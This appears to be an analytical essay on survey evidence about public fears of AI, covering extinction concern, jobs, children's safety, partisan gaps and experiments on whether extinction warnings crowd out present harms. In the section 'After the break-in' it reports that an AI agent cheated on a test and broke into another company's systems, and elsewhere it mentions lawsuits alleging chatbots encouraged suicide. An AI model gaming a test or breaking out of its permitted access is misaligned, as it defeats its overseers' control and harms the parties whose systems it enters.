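The share of people who name AI is uncertain, as two British estimates show. For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults a nearly identical question in the summer of 2024 and weighted the answers. They estimated that 9% of Britons would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons, 37% for pandemics and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. The campaign group PauseAI lists a UK figure of 19% from the Existential Risk Observatory, about twice as high.

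Elsey and Moss also compared their result with YouGov's list, from which 17% of Britons had picked AI in 2023. People chose AI more often from the list than unprompted, but they chose climate change less often, at 38% from the list and 58% unprompted. People may not think of AI until someone suggests it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a pollster's list would remove that fear.

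These surveys are also only partly unprompted, because the questions mention extinction, though respondents have to think of AI themselves. To test whether people now fear what they have seen AI do, a survey would have to ask about AI without mentioning extinction and record whether respondents bring it up.

### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

In June 2023 the think tank behind the April poll showed Americans the extinction statement, and 59% agreed with it while 26% disagreed. In another survey, it asked 1,101 Americans to explain their answers and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed under headings, allowing more than one per comment.

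| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |

Few people dismissed the danger as science fiction. The 3% comes to about ten people, some of whom were speculating about why others were afraid. This is some reassurance for campaigners who feared ridicule. After YouGov's April poll, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, had already wondered in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* whether it still needed to worry about "sounding like 'sci fi'".

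The most common objection was that pandemics, nuclear war or climate change were worse threats than AI. This was partly a response to the statement's wording, because its signatories had compared AI to the first two. Someone could raise this objection and still support safety measures. It was more common among people younger than the median age of 30 (43%) than among older people (28%). Others saw no need to act until AI became dangerous, but didn't explain why there would still be time then.

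The researchers didn't formally sort the comments of people who agreed with the statement, the group in which fiction's influence would matter most to the common account. The table therefore wouldn't include someone who agreed because of *The Terminator*.

### Risk, trust and support for regulation

The answers about personal and future harm come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, ran one wave of the survey in 2021 and two in 2023, questioning 3,500 Americans in all. Between those years, people came to feel more threatened by AI, and they also became more inclined to attribute a mind to it and care about its welfare. In the survey, 71% agreed that a sentient AI would deserve respect, and the median respondent expected sentient AI within five years.

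Support for drastic measures was high. In 2023, 63% of survey respondents backed a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% backed a ban on sentient AI. Nobody had told them what drawbacks such bans might have, and few of them probably had a settled opinion on the subject.

Bullock and colleagues found that perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support for slowing AI development and for bans. Among people with similar backgrounds and levels of trust, those who saw one standard deviation more risk (roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average) were, on average, 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing AI and 0.59 more supportive of bans.

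People who tend to agree with any survey statement could have produced some of these results, since most of the statements about risk and bans were ones a worried person would agree with. The answers about regulation that slows AI provide a partial check. Support averaged 4.90 and opposition 3.40, which add up to 8.3, close to the 8 expected if everyone had answered the two consistently. The tendency to agree was therefore weak, at least on that question.

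People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing development. Bullock and colleagues also conclude that people who trust government favour regulation, but by itself their measure of trust in government had almost no relationship with support for either policy. People who trust one institution tend to trust them all, so a positive relationship appears only when comparing people with similar trust in companies and in AI. Two of the three questions in the measure were also about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the finding may reflect perceived efficacy, the belief that a measure would work, more than trust.

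### Does using AI make people less afraid?

In the 2023 AIMS data, people with more exposure to AI trusted it more, saw slightly less risk in it and were less supportive of slowing it down. The correlation between exposure and perceived risk was −0.11, so exposure accounted for about 1% of the variation in perceived risk. After controlling for age, politics and other characteristics, more exposed people were still less likely to support slowing AI, but no less likely to support bans.

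"Exposure" here combined how often people encountered AI systems with how often they came across news or stories about AI. Testing the common account requires separating the two, because using a chatbot to write a letter might calm the same person an article about extinction would frighten.

By 2026 daily users of AI were nearly as worried about it as everyone else. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in August 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. Because the national figure includes daily users, the gap between them and other Americans is slightly wider than these figures show, but still small.

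A change in who uses AI could explain why using it no longer seems to reassure people, even if its effect on any one person hasn't changed. The first people to try a new technology tend to like it, and warier people join later, when their employer or friends have taken it up.

Suppose that 50 people in a group of 100 are worried about AI, and that none of the 100 ever changes their mind. At first only ten people use AI, three of them worried, so 30% of users and 52% of non-users are worried. Later 60 people use it, 28 of them worried, and the shares rise to 47% of users and 55% of non-users. Worry has risen in both groups, and the gap between them has narrowed from 22 percentage points to 8, only because people have moved from one group to the other.

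National trends also can't show whether using chatbots made people more pessimistic about AI. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a repeated survey, found that people became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society as their understanding and experience of it grew. But people were also reading about extinction during this period, and those who became more pessimistic may not have been those who had used a chatbot.

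A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, can do better by comparing people who start using AI during the study with those who never use it. If the new users' worry rises by 3 points and the others' by 8, the news has probably frightened everyone, and using AI may have softened the effect. But people who were already warming to AI would be more likely to try it, which could also explain the difference. Workers whose employers make them use AI are a better test because they didn't choose to, though they may have more reason than most to fear for their jobs.

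Using chatbots could also reduce one fear and increase another. A person who catches a chatbot in an obvious mistake may find an AI takeover harder to believe in but still dread their bank replacing its staff with chatbots. Regular users are also well placed to notice improvement, and in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

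## 2025 and 2026: fears about jobs, children and AI agents

Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the whole series, which ends with a survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 50 to 64 |
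|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT became famous. Pew worded the question differently in 2021, so the comparison with that year is slightly imprecise. The national figure has barely changed since 2023.

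Between 2023 and 2026, though, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Young adults used to be the least concerned age group, but now only people over 65 are more concerned than they are.

This seems to support the idea that fear comes from experience. Most adults under 30 use chatbots, and according to McClain and Park they are as likely to say these tools hurt their own creativity as to say they help it. But young adults also have most of their working lives ahead of them. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, the largest increase of any age group. They may have become more worried because of the chatbots they use or the careers they expect to have, and Pew's question can't show which.

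### How the 2026 surveys differ

Roser compared five surveys with probability samples, including Pew's. Gallup ran another of the five with Bentley University and describes it in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). A third comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Topline Report* (2026), which covers two waves of interviews with mostly the same people.

| Survey in 2026 | What people judged | Negative | In between | Positive |
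|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Their feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | Whether AI does more harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June and July | AI's impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Harm or good in their day-to-day lives | 55% | no such option | 34% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Harm or good in their day-to-day lives | 53% | no such option | 34% |

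Negative views outnumber positive ones in every row, but the ratio ranges from nearly six to one in Pew's survey to about three to two in Quinnipiac's latest.

Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked about harm and good, but only Gallup let people answer "equal amounts", which probably accounts for much of the difference. Only 9% told Gallup that AI does more good, compared with 34% for Quinnipiac. Quinnipiac's figures were 25 points higher for good but 16 points higher for harm, so many people who choose the middle answer seem to lean towards good. The comparison is imperfect because Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives and Gallup about society in general, and people tend to expect AI to hurt others more than themselves.

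Ipsos ran the remaining survey in Roser's comparison for ABC News and the *Washington Post* in October. In it, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), apparently about the same survey, reports that 57% in total had a negative view and mentions hacking and job loss as reasons.

Whether fear has grown over the past year also depends on the question. Pew's figure rose by 2 points between 2025 and 2026, which could be chance. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports an 11-point increase on Quinnipiac's question between April 2025 and March 2026. The share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good also rose, from 31% to 39%, but Gallup had already recorded 40% in 2023, so the rise since 2025 only returned the figure to about its earlier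 level.

### Work

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected fewer jobs in the country over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected more. Gallup found that 79% expected fewer jobs over ten years, and in May CBS News (2026) found 65%. Annenberg asked a milder question, whether AI's effect on employment would be positive or negative, and 58% said negative.

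People are less worried about their own jobs. In Annenberg's first wave, in February and March, 29% worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours to AI. Another 30% weren't working, so about four in ten of those with jobs were worried.

Polls differ on how many adults under 30 expect fewer jobs. CBS News found 57%, the lowest of any age group, while Gallup found 75% and Pew 73%. The CBS figure may be too low because it comes from YouGov's opt-in panel, and careless respondents on such panels often claim to be under 30. Random clicking would spread their answers evenly over the three options and lower the share expecting fewer jobs. The difference could also come from the wording, but the Gallup and Pew figures are more trustworthy here.

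Job fears often rest on what people imagine rather than what they have seen. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main fear is that AI will put people, including him, out of work. He imagines "a train of self-driving trucks" running day and night along the interstate. His fear doesn't involve a robot uprising, but it is still about an imagined future, much like the fear in 1971, when most Canadians expected computers to cause unemployment.

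Some evidence links using AI at work with more worry about jobs. In September 2025 Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, discussed several Pew surveys with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. Among workers who used AI, 42% expected it to mean fewer job opportunities, compared with 30% of those who didn't. People in office jobs use AI more, so the gap may reflect differences between occupations as much as the effect of using AI.

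Voters' views on banning automation also seem to depend on the industry. According to The Argument, an American magazine that runs its own polls, they oppose a ban in most industries but don't oppose one in software engineering or manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Few voters work in either, so most must have learned about the exposure from the news or from people they know.

### Children and human abilities

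Several families have sued AI companies over the suicides of people who had confided in chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. The cases received wide coverage, and more families sued later that year.

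In the summer of 2026, 61% of Americans told Annenberg that AI would be bad for children's safety online over the next ten years, and 11% thought it would be good. Of the 13 areas in the survey, only privacy drew more pessimism. The lawsuits may have contributed, but "safety online" also covers things like fake sexual images and contact with strangers, and without an earlier measurement we can't tell how much the lawsuits added. People aged 30 to 49, who are the most likely to have children at home, were no more worried (60%) than those aged 50 to 64 (63%), so most people probably didn't learn about these dangers by watching their own children.

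Adults also worry about how AI will affect them. Pew asked people who saw high risks from AI for society to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, from 27%, was that AI would weaken human abilities and connections. Yam quoted a schoolteacher who feared that children would never learn curiosity or problem-solving if AI spared them the struggle of learning. When Pew asked about specific abilities, 53% of Americans said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 50% said it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Elon University's poll asked about 12 human capacities, including social and emotional intelligence, and for every one, more people expected harm than benefit over the next ten years.

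These answers are about ordinary life, and many come from people who have watched colleagues or pupils hand their work to a chatbot. But the fear is old. Many Canadians had the same worry about computers in the early 1970s, when most of them had never used one. The difference is that people now have examples to point to.

### Deception, privacy and electricity bills

When Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) asked Americans to explain in their own words why AI is unsafe, the main reasons were that it gets things wrong, that bad actors can misuse it, and that nobody controls or regulates it enough. The first reason is probably closest to personal experience, since anyone who uses a chatbot can find errors in it. Pew's respondents gave different answers because they were explaining "risks for society", which makes people think of schools and families, while "unsafe" makes them think of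 a faulty product.

Fear of deception also comes from what people see online. Yam and Wiblin discussed a Pew finding that 70% think it's important to be able to tell whether a person or an AI made something, while about half have no confidence that they could. In Annenberg's survey, 51% expected AI to make online news and information less accurate. This fear is unusual in that experience can't easily correct it, since people who have been fooled don't know it.

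Privacy came top of Annenberg's list, with 69% expecting harm. It was also among the most common worries about computers in the 1970s. A March 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general found that 83% were concerned about its effect on personal privacy and 84% about misinformation.

Electricity bills are a newer worry. Data centres use a lot of power, and in Annenberg's first wave 38% expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs, while 14% expected a good one. People experience bills directly, so it's odd that the answers don't match who pays them. Among adults under 30, 53% expected a bad effect, compared with 25% of people over 65, a third of whom weren't sure. Younger adults may have read more about data centres.

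Opposition to building a data centre nearby grew from 49% in late winter to 61% in the summer. Over the same four months, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Annenberg questioned 1,241 people both times, so it could also check whether individuals had changed their minds, and the result was nearly the same. People evidently came to oppose nearby data centres without thinking any worse of AI.

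### What people who use AI fear

Annenberg also grouped its respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month. Heavy users had used it many times or almost every day, and non-users had not used it at all. The table shows the share of each group that expected a negative impact.

| Expected a negative impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
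| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were far less negative about AI as a whole than non-users. The gap was 25 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, which makes it too large to attribute to chance. But the two groups were equally worried about jobs and privacy.

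This is evidence against the version of the common account in which people become afraid by using AI. It doesn't support the opposite view either, that fear comes mostly from ignorance. People who like AI are more likely to use it, so we'd expect heavy users to be less worried about everything, but they aren't less worried about jobs or privacy. They may have learned something worrying about those two subjects from using AI, or the two worries may be unrelated to how much a person likes the technology.

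Fear of extinction showed the reverse pattern in 2023. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never did. People impressed by what a chatbot can do might well find both the benefits and the dangers of AI more believable. But those who never used AI were also less concerned about some causes of extinction unrelated to AI, so part of the difference may come from people who worry about everything on a list, or tick everything on it.

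### Survival, misuse and agents

How many Americans say they fear for human survival depends heavily on how the question is worded. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University Poll found 73% concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten" it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a survey from the same month in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. YouGov set a higher bar by asking about a technology that will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In March, 41% were at least somewhat concerned about that, though they could have had any technology in mind.

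Polls using YouGov's wording, or something close to it, allow a rough comparison over time of concern about AI ending humanity. In April 2023, when people had just read about the pause letter, 46% were concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for nearly the same question in a survey at the end of 2024. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives by September 2026. If moderates fell somewhere in between, about half the country was concerned. Worry about extinction therefore seems to have fallen after the spring of 2023 and then risen above its earlier level, though the polls differed in what they asked beforehand.

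The older fear has persisted alongside newer ones. More Americans say they worry about human survival than did in 2015, and more also expect jobs to disappear. Both fears can rise together because poll respondents don't have to choose between them.

People who are concerned about survival may fear human misuse of AI more than rebellious machines like Skynet. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Since 73% were concerned about survival, at least 25% of Americans must have been both concerned about survival and more worried about misuse. They may be thinking of terrorists with an engineered virus or a government with automated weapons.

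Library users in Australia ranked the two dangers the same way in 1984. Americans in 2026 may also have particular people in mind. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none.

Still, a third of the country is a lot when the question made people choose and hardly anyone outside the field could have described the danger five years earlier. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked separately about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and most Americans said they worried about it.

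### After the break-in

After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people who feared that an AI would escape its makers could cite a news event. Until then, they had to rely on arguments, laboratory tests or films. Ortutay and Sanders write that the possibility of AI evading human control was "once the stuff of science fiction" and is now a more pressing concern.

The polls allow a partial test. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% in March to 53% in September, so the break-in didn't make people gloomier about AI in general. But in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction had risen by 10 points since December 2025. That makes sense if people treated the break-in as news about whether AI can be controlled, rather than about how it will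 affect their daily lives.

But between the break-in and the September polls, leaders of the companies that build the most advanced models called for a slowdown, so people heard about the break-in and the executives' warnings at almost the same time. Quinnipiac's release mentions "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, also from September, begins with that week's warnings. Someone who became afraid in September may have been responding to the executives, and might otherwise have taken the break-in for an ordinary hack.

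The break-in was also less serious than the events of the film. The agent was cheating on a test, and nobody died. To expect human extinction because of it, a person also has to assume that future systems will be far more capable, will pursue aims people don't share and will be impossible to stop. There are serious arguments for each assumption, but nobody has seen any of these things happen. Some people will have taken the assumptions from researchers, and others from *The Terminator*.

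So the agent incidents have probably turned the escape in the film plot into a fear driven by experience, while extinction is still a forecast. Pew's unprompted answers fit this mixture, although they date from before the break-in. Loss of control was the second most common kind of risk people named, but that category included complaints that society would be too slow to regulate AI and that people can no longer tell what is real. Yam said that a notable share of answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and she suspected that films had prepared the public to distrust AI as they never had with smartphones.

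That suspicion is reasonable, and the comparison with earlier technology supports it slightly. When Pew asked about the internet in 1999, 62% liked having access to so much information, and the complaints were about slow connections and, for some, privacy. But Yam also pointed out that people chose to go online, whereas they often can't tell when they are dealing with AI. That would make people uneasy even if there were no films about AI.

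### The new gap between the parties

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats for several years, but by 2025 the parties were about level. In 2021, only 31% of Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited, a smaller share than among Republicans. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that the Democratic share rose to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while the Republican share fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025. Clearer Thinking studied 16 worries about AI in October 2025 and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern.

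Republicans had previously been the more concerned party, but by June 2026, 56% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 49% of Republicans. The size of the gap between the parties depends on the subject.

| Question in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 56% | 49% |
| AI will be bad for the US (Annenberg) | 41% | 36% |
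| AI will be bad for privacy (Annenberg) | 74% | 65% |
| AI will be bad for jobs (Annenberg) | 66% | 50% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (CBS News) | 74% | 56% |
| AI will be bad for the environment (Annenberg) | 58% | 37% |

The partisan gap is even wider for strong fears. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (September 2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

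Experience can't easily explain this. In Annenberg's summer survey, 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans had not used AI in the past month, while 16% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans used it almost every day. Members of both parties could read about the same lawsuits and break-in. If events alone drove fear, conservatives should have become more afraid too. They may have become calmer in 2024 and then more afraid in 2026, which two measurements three years apart would miss, but they didn't end up at the same level of fear as liberals.

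Politics is a more likely cause. Ortutay and Sanders note that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because of competition with China, and that 67% of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI. Many people take their opinion of a new issue from politicians they already trust, and Democrats may also feel that nobody in charge will protect them. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Rutgers found that confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats between late 2024 and August 2026, while it rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The national figure hardly changed, so it doesn't show these opposite shifts.

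The parties also react differently to the people giving the warnings. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested the argument that catastrophic risks deserve concern because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, have warned about them. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not. If the September warnings from executives worked the same way, they would have widened the gap.

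The parties differ in degree. About half of Republicans are more concerned than excited about AI, and only around one in ten people in either party are more excited than concerned. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. This was the largest fall among political groups, although Republicans remained the most trusting.

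### Other countries

*Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows* (Jungco, 2025) describes a survey of 25 countries in which Americans were unusually worried about AI, with about half of adults more worried than excited. A survey of 25 countries can't support the headline's claim about the whole world, but it does show that the American figures are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

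Fear for jobs is more widely shared. In September, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported that Pew's survey of 37 countries had found pessimism about employment and economic inequality, alongside a mix of concern and excitement about AI itself. People in a country that is fairly relaxed about AI can still expect it to cause job losses.

In Britain, King's College London surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026. 41% said they were afraid of AI and 48% would rather avoid it, while 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Yet 43% expected to use it in future, and 26% did not. Some people apparently expect to use a technology they would rather avoid, perhaps because an employer or a bank will leave them little choice.

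British opinion also divides along political lines. Perez and Dutta (2025) used the British Social Attitudes survey and found that people with right-wing views saw the benefits of a range of AI uses more favourably. Their findings were published in July 2025, when American Democrats and Republicans were still about equally concerned about AI. Trump's support for AI may have contributed to the later American gap, but it is unlikely to be the only reason people on the left are more wary.

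## Do warnings of extinction crowd out concern about present harms?

In 2023, soon after the heads of leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article about public arguments over catastrophic risk, quotes the editors as calling "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk "not constructive". The editors and many other critics believed talk of extinction was drawing concern away from biased decisions, lost jobs and misinformation.

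The argument that warnings of extinction distract from present harms is older than ChatGPT. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, who have written popular books about superintelligent machines, told "wonderful stories". In the academic's view, these stories made the subject easy to talk about but didn't necessarily describe the greatest risk.

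Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea of a "finite pool of worry", in which more worry about one danger leaves less for the others. They think superintelligence attracts more than its share of worry because it has charisma, as some animals do. People care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and much less about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. Similarly, a machine that sets out to exterminate humanity makes a good film, while lending software that turns down slightly too many applicants from one ethnic group doesn't, and those applicants may never find out why they were refused.

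Agar and Vilaça think people neglect the danger of climate change, but their reasoning applies equally to present harms from AI. It holds even if AI could cause extinction. They accept that ChatGPT was new evidence that justified a little more worry. They object to the additional worry that comes from Skynet, because someone frightened by a film has learned nothing about the danger and may now worry less about a better-documented one.

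They don't measure any of this, and they acknowledge that the pool of worry might grow. If it does, people could start worrying about extinction without worrying any less about their jobs.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the argument in three survey experiments. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through Prolific in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. The researchers preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data.

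In each study, three groups each read five headlines and opening lines about AI. One group's were about AI as a threat to humanity, another's about its immediate harms to society, and the third's about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in style or political slant.

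Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they rated AI's "capability", or how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be able to cause, a problem. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how likely a problem was with how bad it would be. In the second study they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and what impact it would have if it happened. The third study used all three measures.

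The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
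| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
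| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Most ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly, and in the first study the rise was statistically significant. Reading about extinction evidently made people a little more likely to believe in other harms from AI, which is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts for individual readers.

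The third study is especially useful because its data rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points, on ten-point scales, in ratings of the capability, likelihood or impact of immediate harms. This limit is based on margins of error of between 0.25 and 0.3 points, calculated from the published probabilities.

In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, which is roughly what the critics predict. The fall was 0.42 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study found no such fall, and the two estimates differ by rather more than chance would usually produce. Half the people in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American, so extinction headlines might affect people differently in Britain. But Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies,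 and that many tests can be expected to produce an occasional stray result.

### Which harms people rated higher

In the third study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, whichever headlines they had read. This fits the polls, in which far more Americans expect AI to eliminate jobs than to end humanity.

Respondents rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. This is strange if impact means the amount of damage, because the end of humanity should then score higher than biased hiring. People may have given every bad outcome a high score, or they may have struggled to take an improbable disaster seriously even when asked to suppose that it happened. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had likewise ranked a catastrophic AI accident last in importance.

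The University of Zurich's press release about the experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, quotes Gilardi as saying respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. But the three main measures were capability, likelihood and impact, not worry.

The separate scales are a bigger problem for using the experiments against the distraction argument. A person could rate job losses 8 out of 10 both before and after reading about extinction, yet move them from first to second among the issues they would write to a politician about. The ratings would not show this fall in salience. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks and asked about the importance of other issues in society. These questions come closer to testing salience, but the published article concentrates on the three ratings.

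*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about the experiments, claims more than the data support when it treats them as proof that the distraction claim is false. The post also objects to Hoes's announcement for calling extinction "sci-fi doom". People who think the danger is real could fairly complain about that label, but it didn't affect the results, because participants never saw it.

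### Repeated warnings

The participants read five headlines and answered questions in the same survey, with no later follow-up. The experiments therefore can't show whether the extra concern about catastrophe lasted, or whether years of such headlines would have a different effect from five in one sitting.

The headlines also came late. By February 2024, Americans had been reading warnings of extinction for almost a year, and the control group had presumably seen them too. If those warnings had already drawn concern away from present harms, five more headlines might not have drawn away any more.

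Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied much greater exposure to warnings of extinction. In March 2026, people at Harvard attended a talk, a conversation and a question session about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Afterwards, the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70% probability of extinction or severe loss of human power if AI development continued unimpeded. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it.

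An evening with an advocate can evidently change newcomers' views a great deal, at least for an hour or so. The survey didn't test the distraction argument, though, because it covered only the probability of disaster, people's confidence in their estimates and whether the risk should be a global priority, not whether newcomers came away caring less about present harms such as biased software. They had also chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group.

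AI researchers have had more exposure to talk of extinction than almost anyone. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports what 3,718 of them wrote when asked what worried them most about AI. About 3% named existential risk. More mentioned the control of future systems, and many more mentioned how people use AI outside the laboratory. Researchers had to choose between concerns to answer, which they wouldn't have to do if they rated each one separately. They may be unusually hard to distract, since many have their own opinion of the extinction argument, but long exposure to it has not made extinction their main concern.

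American polls don't fit a strong crowding-out effect either. Between 2024 and 2026, more Americans came to expect job losses, and more named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction. But news about layoffs also increased over those years, so job fears might have grown faster without warnings of extinction.

No other team seems to have published a replication of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as of late 2026. Repeating them would be useful because writers can now cite the break-in at Hugging Face when they warn of extinction, and readers might find it harder to separate such warnings from present harms.

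### Longer articles and longer descriptions

Other researchers have tested whether more text produces more concern. In May 2024, a team gave some Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, gave others one on its risks, and showed a control group only a short definition of AI. Both articles covered everyday subjects such as health care, jobs, public safety and education. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how good or bad AI would be for these four areas and for the quality of life.

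The risk article made the average judgement 0.80 points more negative than the control group's, and the benefit article made it 0.40 points more positive. These effects are much larger than those Bingaman and colleagues found with a single sentence in 2020. The risk article also made people less supportive of developing AI.

The comparison with the control group has a flaw. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that couldn't apply to people who had no article to read. That left 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the groups started at the same size, more than a third of the people given an article are missing from the results, and those who remain may have been more interested in AI to begin with. Comparing the two articles with each other is safer because the same rule applied to both. Their readers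 differed by 1.2 points.

The experiment didn't include an article about extinction, so it tests the distraction argument only indirectly. Still, one result doesn't fit well with the idea that people have a fixed pool of concern. People who read about AI's risks also became 0.22 points more inclined to think that science creates new problems instead of solving old ones. Their distrust had spread from AI to science in general, although some of them may have had AI in mind when they answered, having just read 400 words about it.

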